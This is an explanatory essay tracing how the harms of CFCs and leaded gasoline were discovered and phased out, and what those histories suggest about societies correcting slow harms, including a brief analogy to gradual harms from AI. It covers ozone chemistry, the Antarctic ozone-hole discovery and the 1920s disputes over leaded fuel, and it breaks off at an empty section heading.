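# The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded gasoline as evidence about whether civilization corrects its mistakes

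## What happened to CFCs and leaded gasoline, and what do people infer from it?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and tetraethyl lead are industrial chemicals that most of the world used for decades in the twentieth century and has since almost entirely given up. CFCs are stable gases containing chlorine that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that oil companies mixed into gasoline to make engines run better. CFCs damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Lead from car exhaust damages children's developing brains and contributes to heart disease and strokes in adults. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. Countries dropped leaded gasoline one at a time, without a similar treaty, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it to drivers in July 2021.

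CFCs and leaded gasoline both did slow harm, damage that builds up over years of ordinary use without any single event that reveals it. A driver filling a tank in 1960 saw nothing go wrong, and neither did anyone using hairspray. People eventually stopped using both products, so the two cases are now cited in a dispute about whether societies find and fix such mistakes in time.

### What the chemicals were for

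Thomas Midgley Jr., an American engineer at General Motors, led the teams that introduced both CFCs and leaded gasoline. He was a president of the American Chemical Society and held several of the highest medals in chemistry, although the chemist Jones (2021), in *Can we ever get the lead out?*, describes having expected to find a rogue on the fringes of the profession.

Tetraethyl lead was added to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. An engine gets more power from its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air harder before igniting it. In the engines of 1920, harder compression made part of the mixture explode at the wrong moment, which caused a knocking noise, wasted power and could wreck the engine. Several additives stopped the knock, but most of them worked only in large amounts. With tetraethyl lead, less than half a gram per litre was enough. Midgley announced it in December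 1921, according to Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. By Jones's estimate, an engine could then produce the same power at half the size while burning half the fuel, at a time when gasoline was in short supply.

Chemists already knew that lead was a poison, and Midgley himself had needed a long time to recover from acute lead poisoning. The argument that leaded gasoline was safe depended on the dose being small. Animals survived breathing the exhaust in tests, and according to Jones, Midgley said it would contain too little lead to detect. But burnt tetraethyl lead left deposits inside the engine, so Midgley added bromine and chlorine compounds that made the lead volatile enough to leave through the tailpipe. Gasoline use in the United States also grew, from around 9 billion gallons a year when Midgley did the research to 90 billion in 1970. That was the country's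 peak year for leaded gasoline, and 250,000 tonnes of lead were released.

Once in the body, lead follows the pathways that normally take up calcium. In children these carry it to the brain, where it interferes with development. In adults it settles in the bones, and a pregnant woman can pass lead she absorbed years earlier to her fetus. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme, refers to studies suggesting that leaded gasoline lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points.

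CFCs were first developed to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak in the kitchen could poison a family. In 1928 Midgley's team looked for a substitute for General Motors' refrigerator division and chose a CFC that neither burned nor poisoned people. The company sold it as Freon. Because it reacted with almost nothing, it also suited air conditioners, spray cans and making insulating foam.

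That same inertness caused the damage, because it lets a CFC molecule last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration explains that ultraviolet radiation there breaks the molecule apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone (NOAA (2026)). Bromine from related gases also destroys ozone, and these gases and CFCs are together called "ozone-depleting substances." With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

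Jones judges the two inventions differently because Midgley knew that lead was dangerous and decided that the benefits outweighed the danger, whereas nobody in 1928 could have foreseen what CFCs would do to ozone. Discovering that effect took research of Nobel Prize calibre.

### From invention to ban

The main dates for CFCs:

- 1928: Midgley's team finds the first CFC refrigerant.
- 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, publish the first warning.
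- 1978: The United States bans CFCs from most spray cans, one of the first national rules. Many customers have already stopped buying them.
- 1985: British scientists report the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone over Antarctica each southern spring.
- 1987: Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. It begins with partial cuts, which later revisions turn into a full phase-out, and every country eventually joins.
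- 1996 and 2010: The deadlines for ending CFC production arrive, the earlier one for rich countries and the later one for developing countries. Some uses remain exempt.

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that the world had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the gases already in the atmosphere persist for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which found that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year and may change those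 dates.

For leaded gasoline:

- 1921: Midgley announces that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock.
- 1923 to 1925: Filling stations begin to sell leaded gasoline. Doctors warn against it, workers die making the additive, and some American cities and states suspend sales for a time.
- 1973: The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues its first limits on lead in gasoline. Almost all the gasoline produced in the world contains lead in this decade.
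- 1996: The United States bans leaded gasoline for road vehicles.
- 2002: UNEP and its partners start a campaign to end its use everywhere. At this point 117 countries still use it.
- 2006: Sub-Saharan Africa goes unleaded, and most of the Asia-Pacific region follows by 2007.
- 2021: Algeria runs out in July.

Even the last step did not go quite as planned. According to the trade publication Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, the Algerian energy ministry announced the switch only in June 2021 and expected the national oil company to keep selling leaded fuel until December, but stocks ran out before then.

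The 2021 milestone covered only road vehicles, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, though many headlines omitted this limit. Small piston-engine aircraft were still burning leaded fuel at airports around the world when Jones wrote in November 2021. The end of leaded gasoline removed the largest source of lead pollution, but lead also remains in some paints and most car batteries.

### Five steps and a lag

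Whether these histories count as successes depends on how one defines a society correcting itself. For the purpose of comparing them, self-correction has five steps, and a society can stall at any of them: people notice a harm, trace its cause, decide to act, replace the cause, and verify that the harm recedes.

The steps need not come in that order. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a cause of ozone loss in 1974, eleven years before anyone observed the loss. With lead, people had known for centuries that it was poisonous, and doctors objected to leaded gasoline within a few years of the first sales, but the decision to phase it out took most of the century.

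Replacement can go wrong too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which eventually replaced CFCs in cooling, don't deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat. Governments therefore had to amend the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) marks the anniversary of that amendment. One can read the amendment as a second correction or as a sign that the first was careless.

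The lead phase-out was fairly easy to verify because a blood test measures exposure directly. According to EPA figures, the median blood lead level in American children aged one to five fell by 96 per cent between 1976 and 2018. Ozone recovery is harder to verify because weather also affects the size of the hole. The hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had kept the air cold, which favoured ozone loss. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. A correction can therefore be working even in a bad year, and only a long series of measurements can show that it is.

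The other measure is the response lag, the time between the first credible warning of a harm and the end of its cause. For CFCs, the lag was 22 years in rich countries (1974 to 1996) and 36 years for the world (1974 to 2010). For leaded gasoline in cars, it was nearly a century, from the early 1920s to 2021. Both figures depend on judgement. Someone who thinks the doctors of the 1920s had suspicions rather than evidence might start counting in the 1960s, when better measurements of lead in the environment appeared, and get a lag closer to 55 years. Someone who includes aircraft fuel would not count 2021 as the end. The lag also doesn't measure how much damage was done in the meantime, which depends on how fast use was growing.

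### Two readings of the same history

Optimists point out that these problems were hard to solve. People can't see ozone thinning or feel a few micrograms of lead in their blood, the products were popular, and whole industries were built around them. Scientists still found the harms. American shoppers gave up CFC spray cans because of a forecast that the ozone layer would shrink by a few per cent in a century. After scientists discovered that Antarctica had already lost about half its springtime ozone, governments that agreed on little else signed a treaty within about two years, and emissions of CFCs and related gases fell by more than 99 per cent. Car makers redesigned their engines, and the number of countries selling leaded gasoline to drivers fell from 117 to zero in nineteen years. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, who led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to find out what was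 destroying the ozone, told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that both cases belong to a series of near-misses that became "amazing success stories". On this view, a society with open science and a public that makes demands does notice slow harms, and can then act faster than cynics expect.

Pessimists emphasize how long it took to phase out leaded gasoline. Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reported that it disappeared nearly a century after doctors first objected to it, although lead was a known poison and a less harmful fuel was always possible. If a society needs a hundred years for an easy case, pessimists doubt it can handle a hard one. The children who grew up breathing exhaust in the meantime never regained the IQ points they lost. The response to ozone depletion was quicker but owed more to luck. The experts'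 forecast was wrong by decades, nobody predicted the hole, and had the chemistry been somewhat worse, the discovery might have come too late to help. The phase-out is also incomplete. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because the treaty's drafters assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues, including Solomon (2026), find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

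The two camps largely agree about what happened. UNEP estimates that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, and optimists cite that number as the size of the achievement. If the estimate is anywhere near right, it also implies an enormous death toll from the years when the fuel was still sold despite published warnings. The camps disagree about whether to judge a correction by the fact that it came or by what people lost before it did, and about how well two cases that ended well represent all slow harms.

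These disputes about chemicals bear on artificial intelligence because some of the harms people fear from AI would also arrive gradually, without a visible disaster. People might lose skills they no longer practise, or institutions might come to depend on automated judgements that none of their staff can check. Someone who expects society to catch such problems in time can point to the ozone layer, and someone who doubts it can point to the hundred years of leaded gasoline. The comparison needs care, because laboratories could measure CFCs in the air and lead in the blood, and the harms from AI may leave no such physical trace.

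## How was the damage to the ozone layer discovered?

In 1985, British scientists reported an ozone loss that differed from the one Molina and Rowland had warned of. Nobody had expected the place, the season or the layer of air in which it occurred.

### Where do the CFCs go?

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured the air on board the research ship Shackleton as it sailed from England to Antarctica. He had invented a detector that could pick out a few dozen CFC molecules among a trillion others. He had already found one of these gases, CFC-11, in the air near his home in western Ireland, and on the ship he found it in every sample. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls being struck that the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as manufacturers had ever made, so apparently nothing was removing it. Lovelock and his co-authors stated in their 1973 paper that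 the gases posed "no conceivable hazard."

Rowland was a specialist in radioactive tracers whom the US Atomic Energy Commission had funded since 1956. In 1973 he added a study of CFC-11 to his yearly proposal because he wanted to know where the gas would end up. The commission agreed on condition that he pay for the study out of money already meant for radioactivity research. Mario Molina, who joined the group later that year, chose the problem from several on offer. Neither man had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

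Molina and Rowland began by looking for something in the lower atmosphere that could remove CFC-11. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and a reactive fragment called the hydroxyl radical reacts with almost anything that contains a carbon–hydrogen bond. None of these processes removes CFC-11. Only ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 220 nanometres will split it, and oxygen and ozone absorb that light before it reaches the lower atmosphere. A molecule therefore has to rise to an altitude of 25 or 30 kilometres before it breaks down. Very few are that high at any moment, so Molina and Rowland estimated that the average CFC-11 molecule would last 40 to 55 years. Two decades later, the best estimate from measurements was 50 years.

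When the molecule does split, it releases chlorine atoms, and these react with ozone in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Losing the free atom also matters, because it would otherwise probably have joined an oxygen molecule to make new ozone. The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can react with another ozone molecule.

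Chlorine sometimes reacts with methane instead of ozone, which limits the damage because the resulting hydrogen chloride does not destroy ozone. But at an altitude of 30 kilometres, a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, and hydrogen chloride can later break up and return its chlorine to the cycle. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total. Industry was then releasing around a million tons of CFCs a year.

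In 1974 Molina and Rowland proposed that CFCs break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound there. The following year two research groups collected samples by sending up balloons carrying empty containers with valves that opened at a set pressure. The concentration of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as the two chemists had calculated. This was good evidence that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there, although it didn't show that any ozone had been lost.

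### Forecasts that kept changing

Estimates of how much ozone would be lost varied widely. Accounts differ even about the first forecast. Susan Solomon remembers it as a few per cent in a century, while *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, gives 7 to 13 per cent. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question in 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1984. According to *Reason*, the academy had concluded by 1984 that total ozone might even increase.

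The forecasts swung partly because they depended on the speeds of many reactions, which chemists had to measure one by one in the laboratory. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, describes several of these revisions in *The Background of an Ozone Researcher*. One reaction involving nitric oxide turned out to be about 40 times faster than earlier measurements had suggested, and that correction alone reduced the damage scientists expected from high-flying aircraft. Nitrogen oxides also bind chlorine into compounds that don't destroy ozone, so errors about nitrogen led to errors about chlorine.

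There was more agreement about where the loss would appear. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that scientists expected it first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Crutzen had calculated in 1974 that ozone there might eventually fall by as much as 40 per cent. But there is little ozone at that height, so the total ozone overhead would shrink by only about 1 per cent per decade. Ozone levels naturally vary so much that observers expected to need ten years or more to detect such a change. Rowland recalls, however, that the Academy concluded in its 1982 report that some ozone had already disappeared between 35 and 40 kilometres, where the theory predicted the loss.

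By 1984, the theory that CFCs destroy ozone seemed sound, and ozone loss seemed likely to be slow. Forecasts differed on how much ozone would be lost, but resolving that difference would not have helped much, because they all left out the chemistry that was already destroying ozone over Antarctica.

### The measurements at Halley Bay

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that loss in May 1985. Their measurements came from Halley Bay, a station Britain had set up for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a coordinated worldwide research programme. Observers there used a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument designed in the 1920s. It measures the ozone overhead by comparing the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. Scientists express the result in Dobson units,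 and a hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The world average is about 300 units.

The early measurements at Halley Bay provided a baseline. Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, had expected ozone to build up through the winter to a spring peak, as it does in the Arctic, but it stayed level until mid-spring and then rose sharply in November. Dobson realised that a strong ring of winds, the polar vortex, must be keeping ozone-rich air out until the ring broke up. This pattern was therefore normal for Antarctica, and the October average stayed between 300 and 320 units through the 1960s. It began to fall in the late 1970s and was below 200 in 1984.

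That is a loss of somewhat more than a third, a little less than the half Solomon mentioned to Drollette. Shanklin was the first to plot the whole series of spring minimums, and the plot convinced Farman that something was happening. Shanklin at first thought the loss might be peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest," according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

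In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin plotted the rising concentration of CFC-11 upside down beside the falling ozone, so that the two curves matched. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. They also criticised the common habit of modelling the atmosphere at 30 degrees north and applying the result to the whole planet. According to Crutzen, they were right to suspect chlorine, though not through the particular reactions they proposed.

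### What happened to the satellite data?

NASA had been measuring ozone over Antarctica from its Nimbus-7 satellite since late 1978, but it didn't announce the hole first. A popular story attributes this to quality-control software. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, an online essay, the software flagged the low readings as errors, and they sat in an archive for years. In other versions, the software deleted them.

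The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard that advanced statistical methods were to blame for NASA not discovering the ozone hole first, and he tried to find out where the story came from. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he printed a letter from Richard McPeters, who ran NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters traced the story to a television interview in which a NASA colleague, who had not been working on ozone processing at the time, gave a wrong explanation for why the agency hadn't been first.

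The letter and the later article by Bhartia and McPeters give roughly this sequence:

- October 1983: Ozone over Antarctica falls below 180 Dobson units. Shanklin writes to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites confirm his low readings, but the letter goes to a group that works with balloons.
- Mid-1984: The processing team, which is running about nine months behind, reaches the October data and notices a sudden jump in the number of flagged values. It checks them against the American station at the South Pole, which has reported a normal 300 units.
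- October 1984: New readings from the South Pole agree with the satellite.
- December 1984: The team submits a summary of its findings to a conference due to take place in Prague the following August.
- May 1985: Farman and his colleagues publish.
- August 1985: Pawan Bhartia presents the first satellite map of the hole in Prague.

The software flagged values below 180 units, because nobody had ever made a reliable measurement that low, but it kept them in the files. It also calculated ozone by comparing each reading with a set of standard profiles, the lowest of which contained 200 units, so it couldn't process much smaller amounts reliably. The team was delayed instead by the South Pole reading, which was wrong because the operator had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The team couldn't use the correct readings from Halley Bay, because the British Antarctic Survey didn't send them to the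 world ozone archive in Canada.

This account comes from NASA staff defending NASA, and Farman was more critical. In an oral history quoted on the blog RealClimate, he said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data without anyone noticing. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours of processing. They submitted their conference summary five months before the British paper appeared, which settles the main point in their favour. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the RealClimate post in 2017, had himself repeated the popular version of the story before he looked into it. He now blames poor communication between isolated groups.

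Shanklin commented under Schmidt's post that he had asked NASA's satellite group about the low ozone values and never got a reply, which he called fortunate. In 1984 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in Greece, but hardly anyone took notice. One of Schmidt's readers reports that other delegates told Chubachi to check his calibration.

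The satellite's main contribution was to show how large the hole was, since Halley Bay measured ozone at only one location and the images presented in Prague covered a continent. Rowland borrowed one of the images from NASA's Donald Heath at a meeting in Salzburg later that month and passed it to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November 1985.

### Why had no model predicted it?

According to the chemistry known in 1974, ozone in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica should have been fairly safe. Most of the chlorine there is bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. Free oxygen atoms are also scarce at that height, so the second step of the ozone-destroying cycle rarely happens.

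Solomon and three colleagues, one of them Rowland, proposed an answer in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, published in 1986. In winter the vortex traps the same air in darkness for months, and it cools to around −80°C. Thin clouds then form, although the stratosphere is normally too dry for them. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other:

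HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, and when the Sun returns in spring, even weak light splits it into chlorine atoms. This explained why the ozone disappeared in September and October rather than in midwinter.

Chemists still had to explain what stopped nitrogen oxides from binding the chlorine again. On a flight home from a workshop in Colorado in early 1986, Crutzen had the idea that the nitrogen might freeze out of the air as nitric acid. Within about a week of hearing this, Frank Arnold of the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics in Heidelberg had shown that particles of nitric acid and water could form at temperatures about 10 degrees higher than ice particles could. An American group reached the same conclusion independently.

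Molina, working with Luisa Molina, then found a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of chlorine's first reaction with ozone, combine with each other, and sunlight breaks up the result:

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

At the end of the cycle, both chlorine atoms are free again, and two ozone molecules have become three oxygen molecules. Because the cycle requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to collide, doubling their concentration makes it run four times as fast. This helps explain why CFCs accumulated steadily for decades with no visible effect at Halley Bay before ozone there dropped by a third within about ten years.

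The models did not produce an ozone hole because they included only reactions between gases. Much of what they left out had already been published. Scientists had published satellite sightings of the polar clouds in 1982. Crutzen and two colleagues had considered a related reaction on the surfaces of particles in 1975, but faulty laboratory measurements persuaded chemists for years that it was unimportant. Rowland had given a conference paper on chlorine reactions at surfaces in 1984. In the oral history, Farman attributed the omission to theoretical chemists having no idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like, and he included himself among those who should have thought of looking there.

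### The flights of 1987

In 1986, chlorine was still only one of several proposed explanations for the ozone loss. Some meteorologists thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Another group suspected natural nitrogen compounds, whose levels rise and fall with the 11-year solar cycle. Shanklin thought the Halley Bay record already ruled out the solar explanation, because it covered more than one cycle. Colder springs also seemed a possible cause until it became clear that the cooling came after the ozone loss. Ozone warms the air by absorbing ultraviolet light, so air that has lost its ozone warms more slowly in spring.

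Only the chlorine theory predicted that the air inside the vortex would contain large amounts of chlorine monoxide. In 1986, a team on Solomon's expedition to McMurdo Station measured the gas from the ground and found the most, around one part per billion, at the altitudes where ozone was disappearing. In 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane, the ER-2, from Punta Arenas in Chile into the vortex with instruments to measure both chlorine monoxide and ozone.

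On the first successful flight, on 23 August, James Anderson's instrument measured chlorine monoxide at parts-per-billion levels as soon as the plane entered the vortex. Ozone levels were almost the same inside and outside the vortex, because sunlight had returned only a few days earlier. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone inside the vortex was gone. The vortex had a ragged edge that day, and chlorine monoxide was high wherever ozone was low along the flight path.

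The two flights together are stronger evidence than either alone. Rising air could have lowered the ozone level, but it would not be expected to bring chlorine monoxide with it, let alone three weeks before the ozone loss. By coincidence, governments also adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had analysed the measurements that settled the cause.

### Was the discovery lucky?

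Crutzen called it "a close call." The history might have gone differently at several points, some of which support his view better than others.

By 1974 scientists understood much of the chemistry of ozone destruction, largely because of a dispute about aircraft. Around 1970 the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France together were planning fleets of supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere. Crutzen had just shown that nitrogen oxides, which are present in jet exhaust, destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle. An American study of the airliners dismissed the effect, but in 1971 the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston calculated that the planned fleets might cut the ozone layer by about half. Johnston told Physics Today (1995) that Congress had already decided against the American airliner by the time he finished, and the large fleets were never built, mainly for economic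 reasons. But his warning led the American, British and French governments to fund big research programmes on the stratosphere, which was then poorly understood.

Those programmes also led researchers to study chlorine. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the chlorine cycle in 1973, before Molina and Rowland, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, but they had not identified a large source of chlorine. Crutzen was searching for one in early 1974 and had considered DDT. He had just read Lovelock's paper when Molina and Rowland sent him theirs. Several people were so close to the answer that someone else would probably have suspected CFCs soon if Molina and Rowland had not.

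Crutzen argues that if Farman's group had given up its measurements, the hole might have been discovered much later and a second hole might have opened over the far north. Schmidt disagrees, arguing that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported the first one. The dates support Schmidt's view. Bhartia was going to show his map in August 1985 regardless of what Farman published, and he told NASA that his team was confident by December 1984 that the hole was real.

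But the satellite had been in orbit for less than seven years, and its ozone instruments had deteriorated so badly in the first year that an international panel judged them unfit to detect the small changes that modellers expected. The argument over whether the hole was new or part of a natural cycle would have lasted longer without the three decades of readings from Halley Bay.

One objection to calling the discovery luck is that nearly all of the work behind it was deliberately funded. The Atomic Energy Commission let a radiochemist use its funding to study refrigerant gases. Governments built Halley Bay for a scientific year and kept observers there for decades afterwards, when full details of the readings could take more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship. None of these funders was looking for damage from CFCs, but a country that funds a lot of open-ended research and keeps its measurements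 going can expect some of that work to reveal problems.

This reply seems right about the research but overstates how well the institutions worked together. The shared archive lacked the best record and contained a faulty one. Farman complained that agencies would spend millions of dollars launching a satellite but would not pay one person's salary to look at the data it sent back.

Some ozone losses became apparent only after researchers analyzed existing measurements differently. In 1985 the standard analyses showed no significant loss over the northern mid-latitudes. Rowland and Neil Harris then reanalyzed the measurements from Arosa, Switzerland, which began in 1931, treating each calendar month as a separate series. They found a significant decline in several autumn and winter months after 1970, which the yearly figures had hidden because ozone varies much more in some months than in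 others. An international panel later found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. Its assessment was the first official one to report significant losses over heavily populated countries, and Rowland credits it, along with the Antarctic hole, with changing CFC producers' minds.

Crutzen made another point in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), which the argument from funding does not rebut. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone than chlorine. Chlorine needs cold clouds to free it from its harmless compounds, whereas most bromine in the stratosphere is already in an active form. If the chemical industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in refrigerants and spray cans, Crutzen argues, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew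 enough to identify the cause.

The idea is plausible because companies did make related gases that contain bromine, the halons, though in much smaller quantities. Stations around the world already had Dobson's instruments, so a loss on that scale would almost certainly have been noticed. Explaining it would have been harder. After 1985, scientists took more than two years to prove what was causing the Antarctic hole, even with a decade of earlier work on chlorine. In 1970 they would have had almost no research to build on, and the missing ozone would have been over cities and farmland.

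## Why did warnings about leaded gasoline fail for fifty years?

The doctors who objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s already knew well that lead was poisonous, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs first had to discover that the gases could do any harm. The doctors disagreed with the companies about how much lead people would absorb. A federal committee settled that dispute in the companies' favour in 1926, and nearly forty years passed before a scientist with new measurements seriously challenged the result.

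### What the companies knew before the first sale

In October 1922, four months before filling stations began to sell leaded gasoline, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned in a letter that tetraethyl lead was "a serious menace to the public health." He predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a senior colleague wanted the service to run experiments, but the director of the division concerned objected that these might take a year and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had looked into the danger. Midgley replied that the question had received very serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken."

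General Motors also knew of other ways to stop engine knock. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, found in the company's files that Charles Kettering, its head of research and Midgley's boss, distinguished between "high percentage" and "low percentage" additives. High-percentage additives such as benzene and ethanol had to make up between a tenth and a half of the fuel, far more than tetraethyl lead did. In October 1921, two months before the lead discovery, Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol. According to Kitman (2000), in *The Secret History of Lead*, he told the audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages."

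The disadvantages of benzene and ethanol mattered more in aircraft than in cars. Pure benzene freezes at about 4°C, and ethanol holds less energy than gasoline, so an aircraft might need a third more of it for the same flight. Blending eased both problems. But the lead needed to treat a gallon of gasoline cost only about a penny, and General Motors could patent its use, whereas anyone with a still could make alcohol. In March 1923 Midgley estimated that the company could capture a fifth of the American gasoline market and take in three cents on each gallon. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, puts that revenue at about $36 million a year.

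Midgley nevertheless told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that, as far as science knew, only lead would prevent engine knock. That was untrue. Five months later, a Standard Oil executive wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded gasoline. The files Kovarik cites show that progress in engines did not depend on lead in 1925. They are weaker evidence that the alternatives could have supplied the whole country at an acceptable price, and benzene is itself toxic.

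### The poisonings of 1924

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse, and several ended up in straitjackets. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely poisoned out of 49, while Kovarik gives seven dead and 33 in hospital. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard." Others had already died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey. Deepwater workers called one building the House of the Butterflies because colleagues would stop mid-conversation to snatch at imaginary insects.

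New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel, and New York kept its ban for more than three years. But the men who died had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, and gasoline contained only about one part in 1,300. Their deaths proved that the additive was dangerous to make, but the companies rightly pointed out that this did not prove the exhaust was dangerous to breathe.

The companies relied for evidence about exhaust on the US Bureau of Mines, which had exposed animals to it and released reassuring results the day after the last Bayway death. General Motors paid for the experiments and gained more control over them with each contract. The September 1923 agreement left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit manuscripts for "comment and criticism." Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a new joint venture of General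 Motors and Standard Oil, had the words changed to "comment, criticism, and approval." Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected to the experiments because the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up in them.

Ethyl stopped selling its lead additive on 5 May 1925. Fifteen days later, the Surgeon General gathered roughly a hundred people from industry, medicine and the unions in Washington.

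### One day in Washington

Cumming told the meeting at the start that no federal law allowed his service to restrict tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), a verbatim record, shows that the two sides disagreed mainly about what to do while nobody knew whether tetraethyl lead endangered public health.

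Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would make the world's oil last longer, and said it should be given up only on proof, not out of fear. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who did Ethyl's medical research, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop selling the fuel "from that moment," but said it would not stop on the basis of opinions.

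Hamilton replied that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that seldom caused striking symptoms. She said a careful employer could limit exposure in a factory, but nobody could supervise every garage in the country. She pointed out that Britain had replaced a toxic varnish used on fighter planes after twelve deaths, even at the height of the war. She asked American chemists to make the same effort to replace lead.

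Health officers from Ohio reported that they had looked for people made ill by the fuel and found none. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on poison gases, thought this meant little, because ordinary doctors would not recognise the illness. He said doctors in the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to diagnose mercury poisoning even in men whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water. He also said the companies had asked him and other scientists in 1922 to study tetraethyl lead, but had dropped the idea when the scientists insisted on working independently. Ethyl's president answered that the company had gone to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

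The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to report by 1 January if possible. At the request of Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, it specified that only public money would fund their work. Some delegates also wanted to demand that sales stay suspended in the meantime. Howard objected "most strenuously," and the final resolution instead praised Ethyl for having stopped sales voluntarily.

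### The study of 252 men

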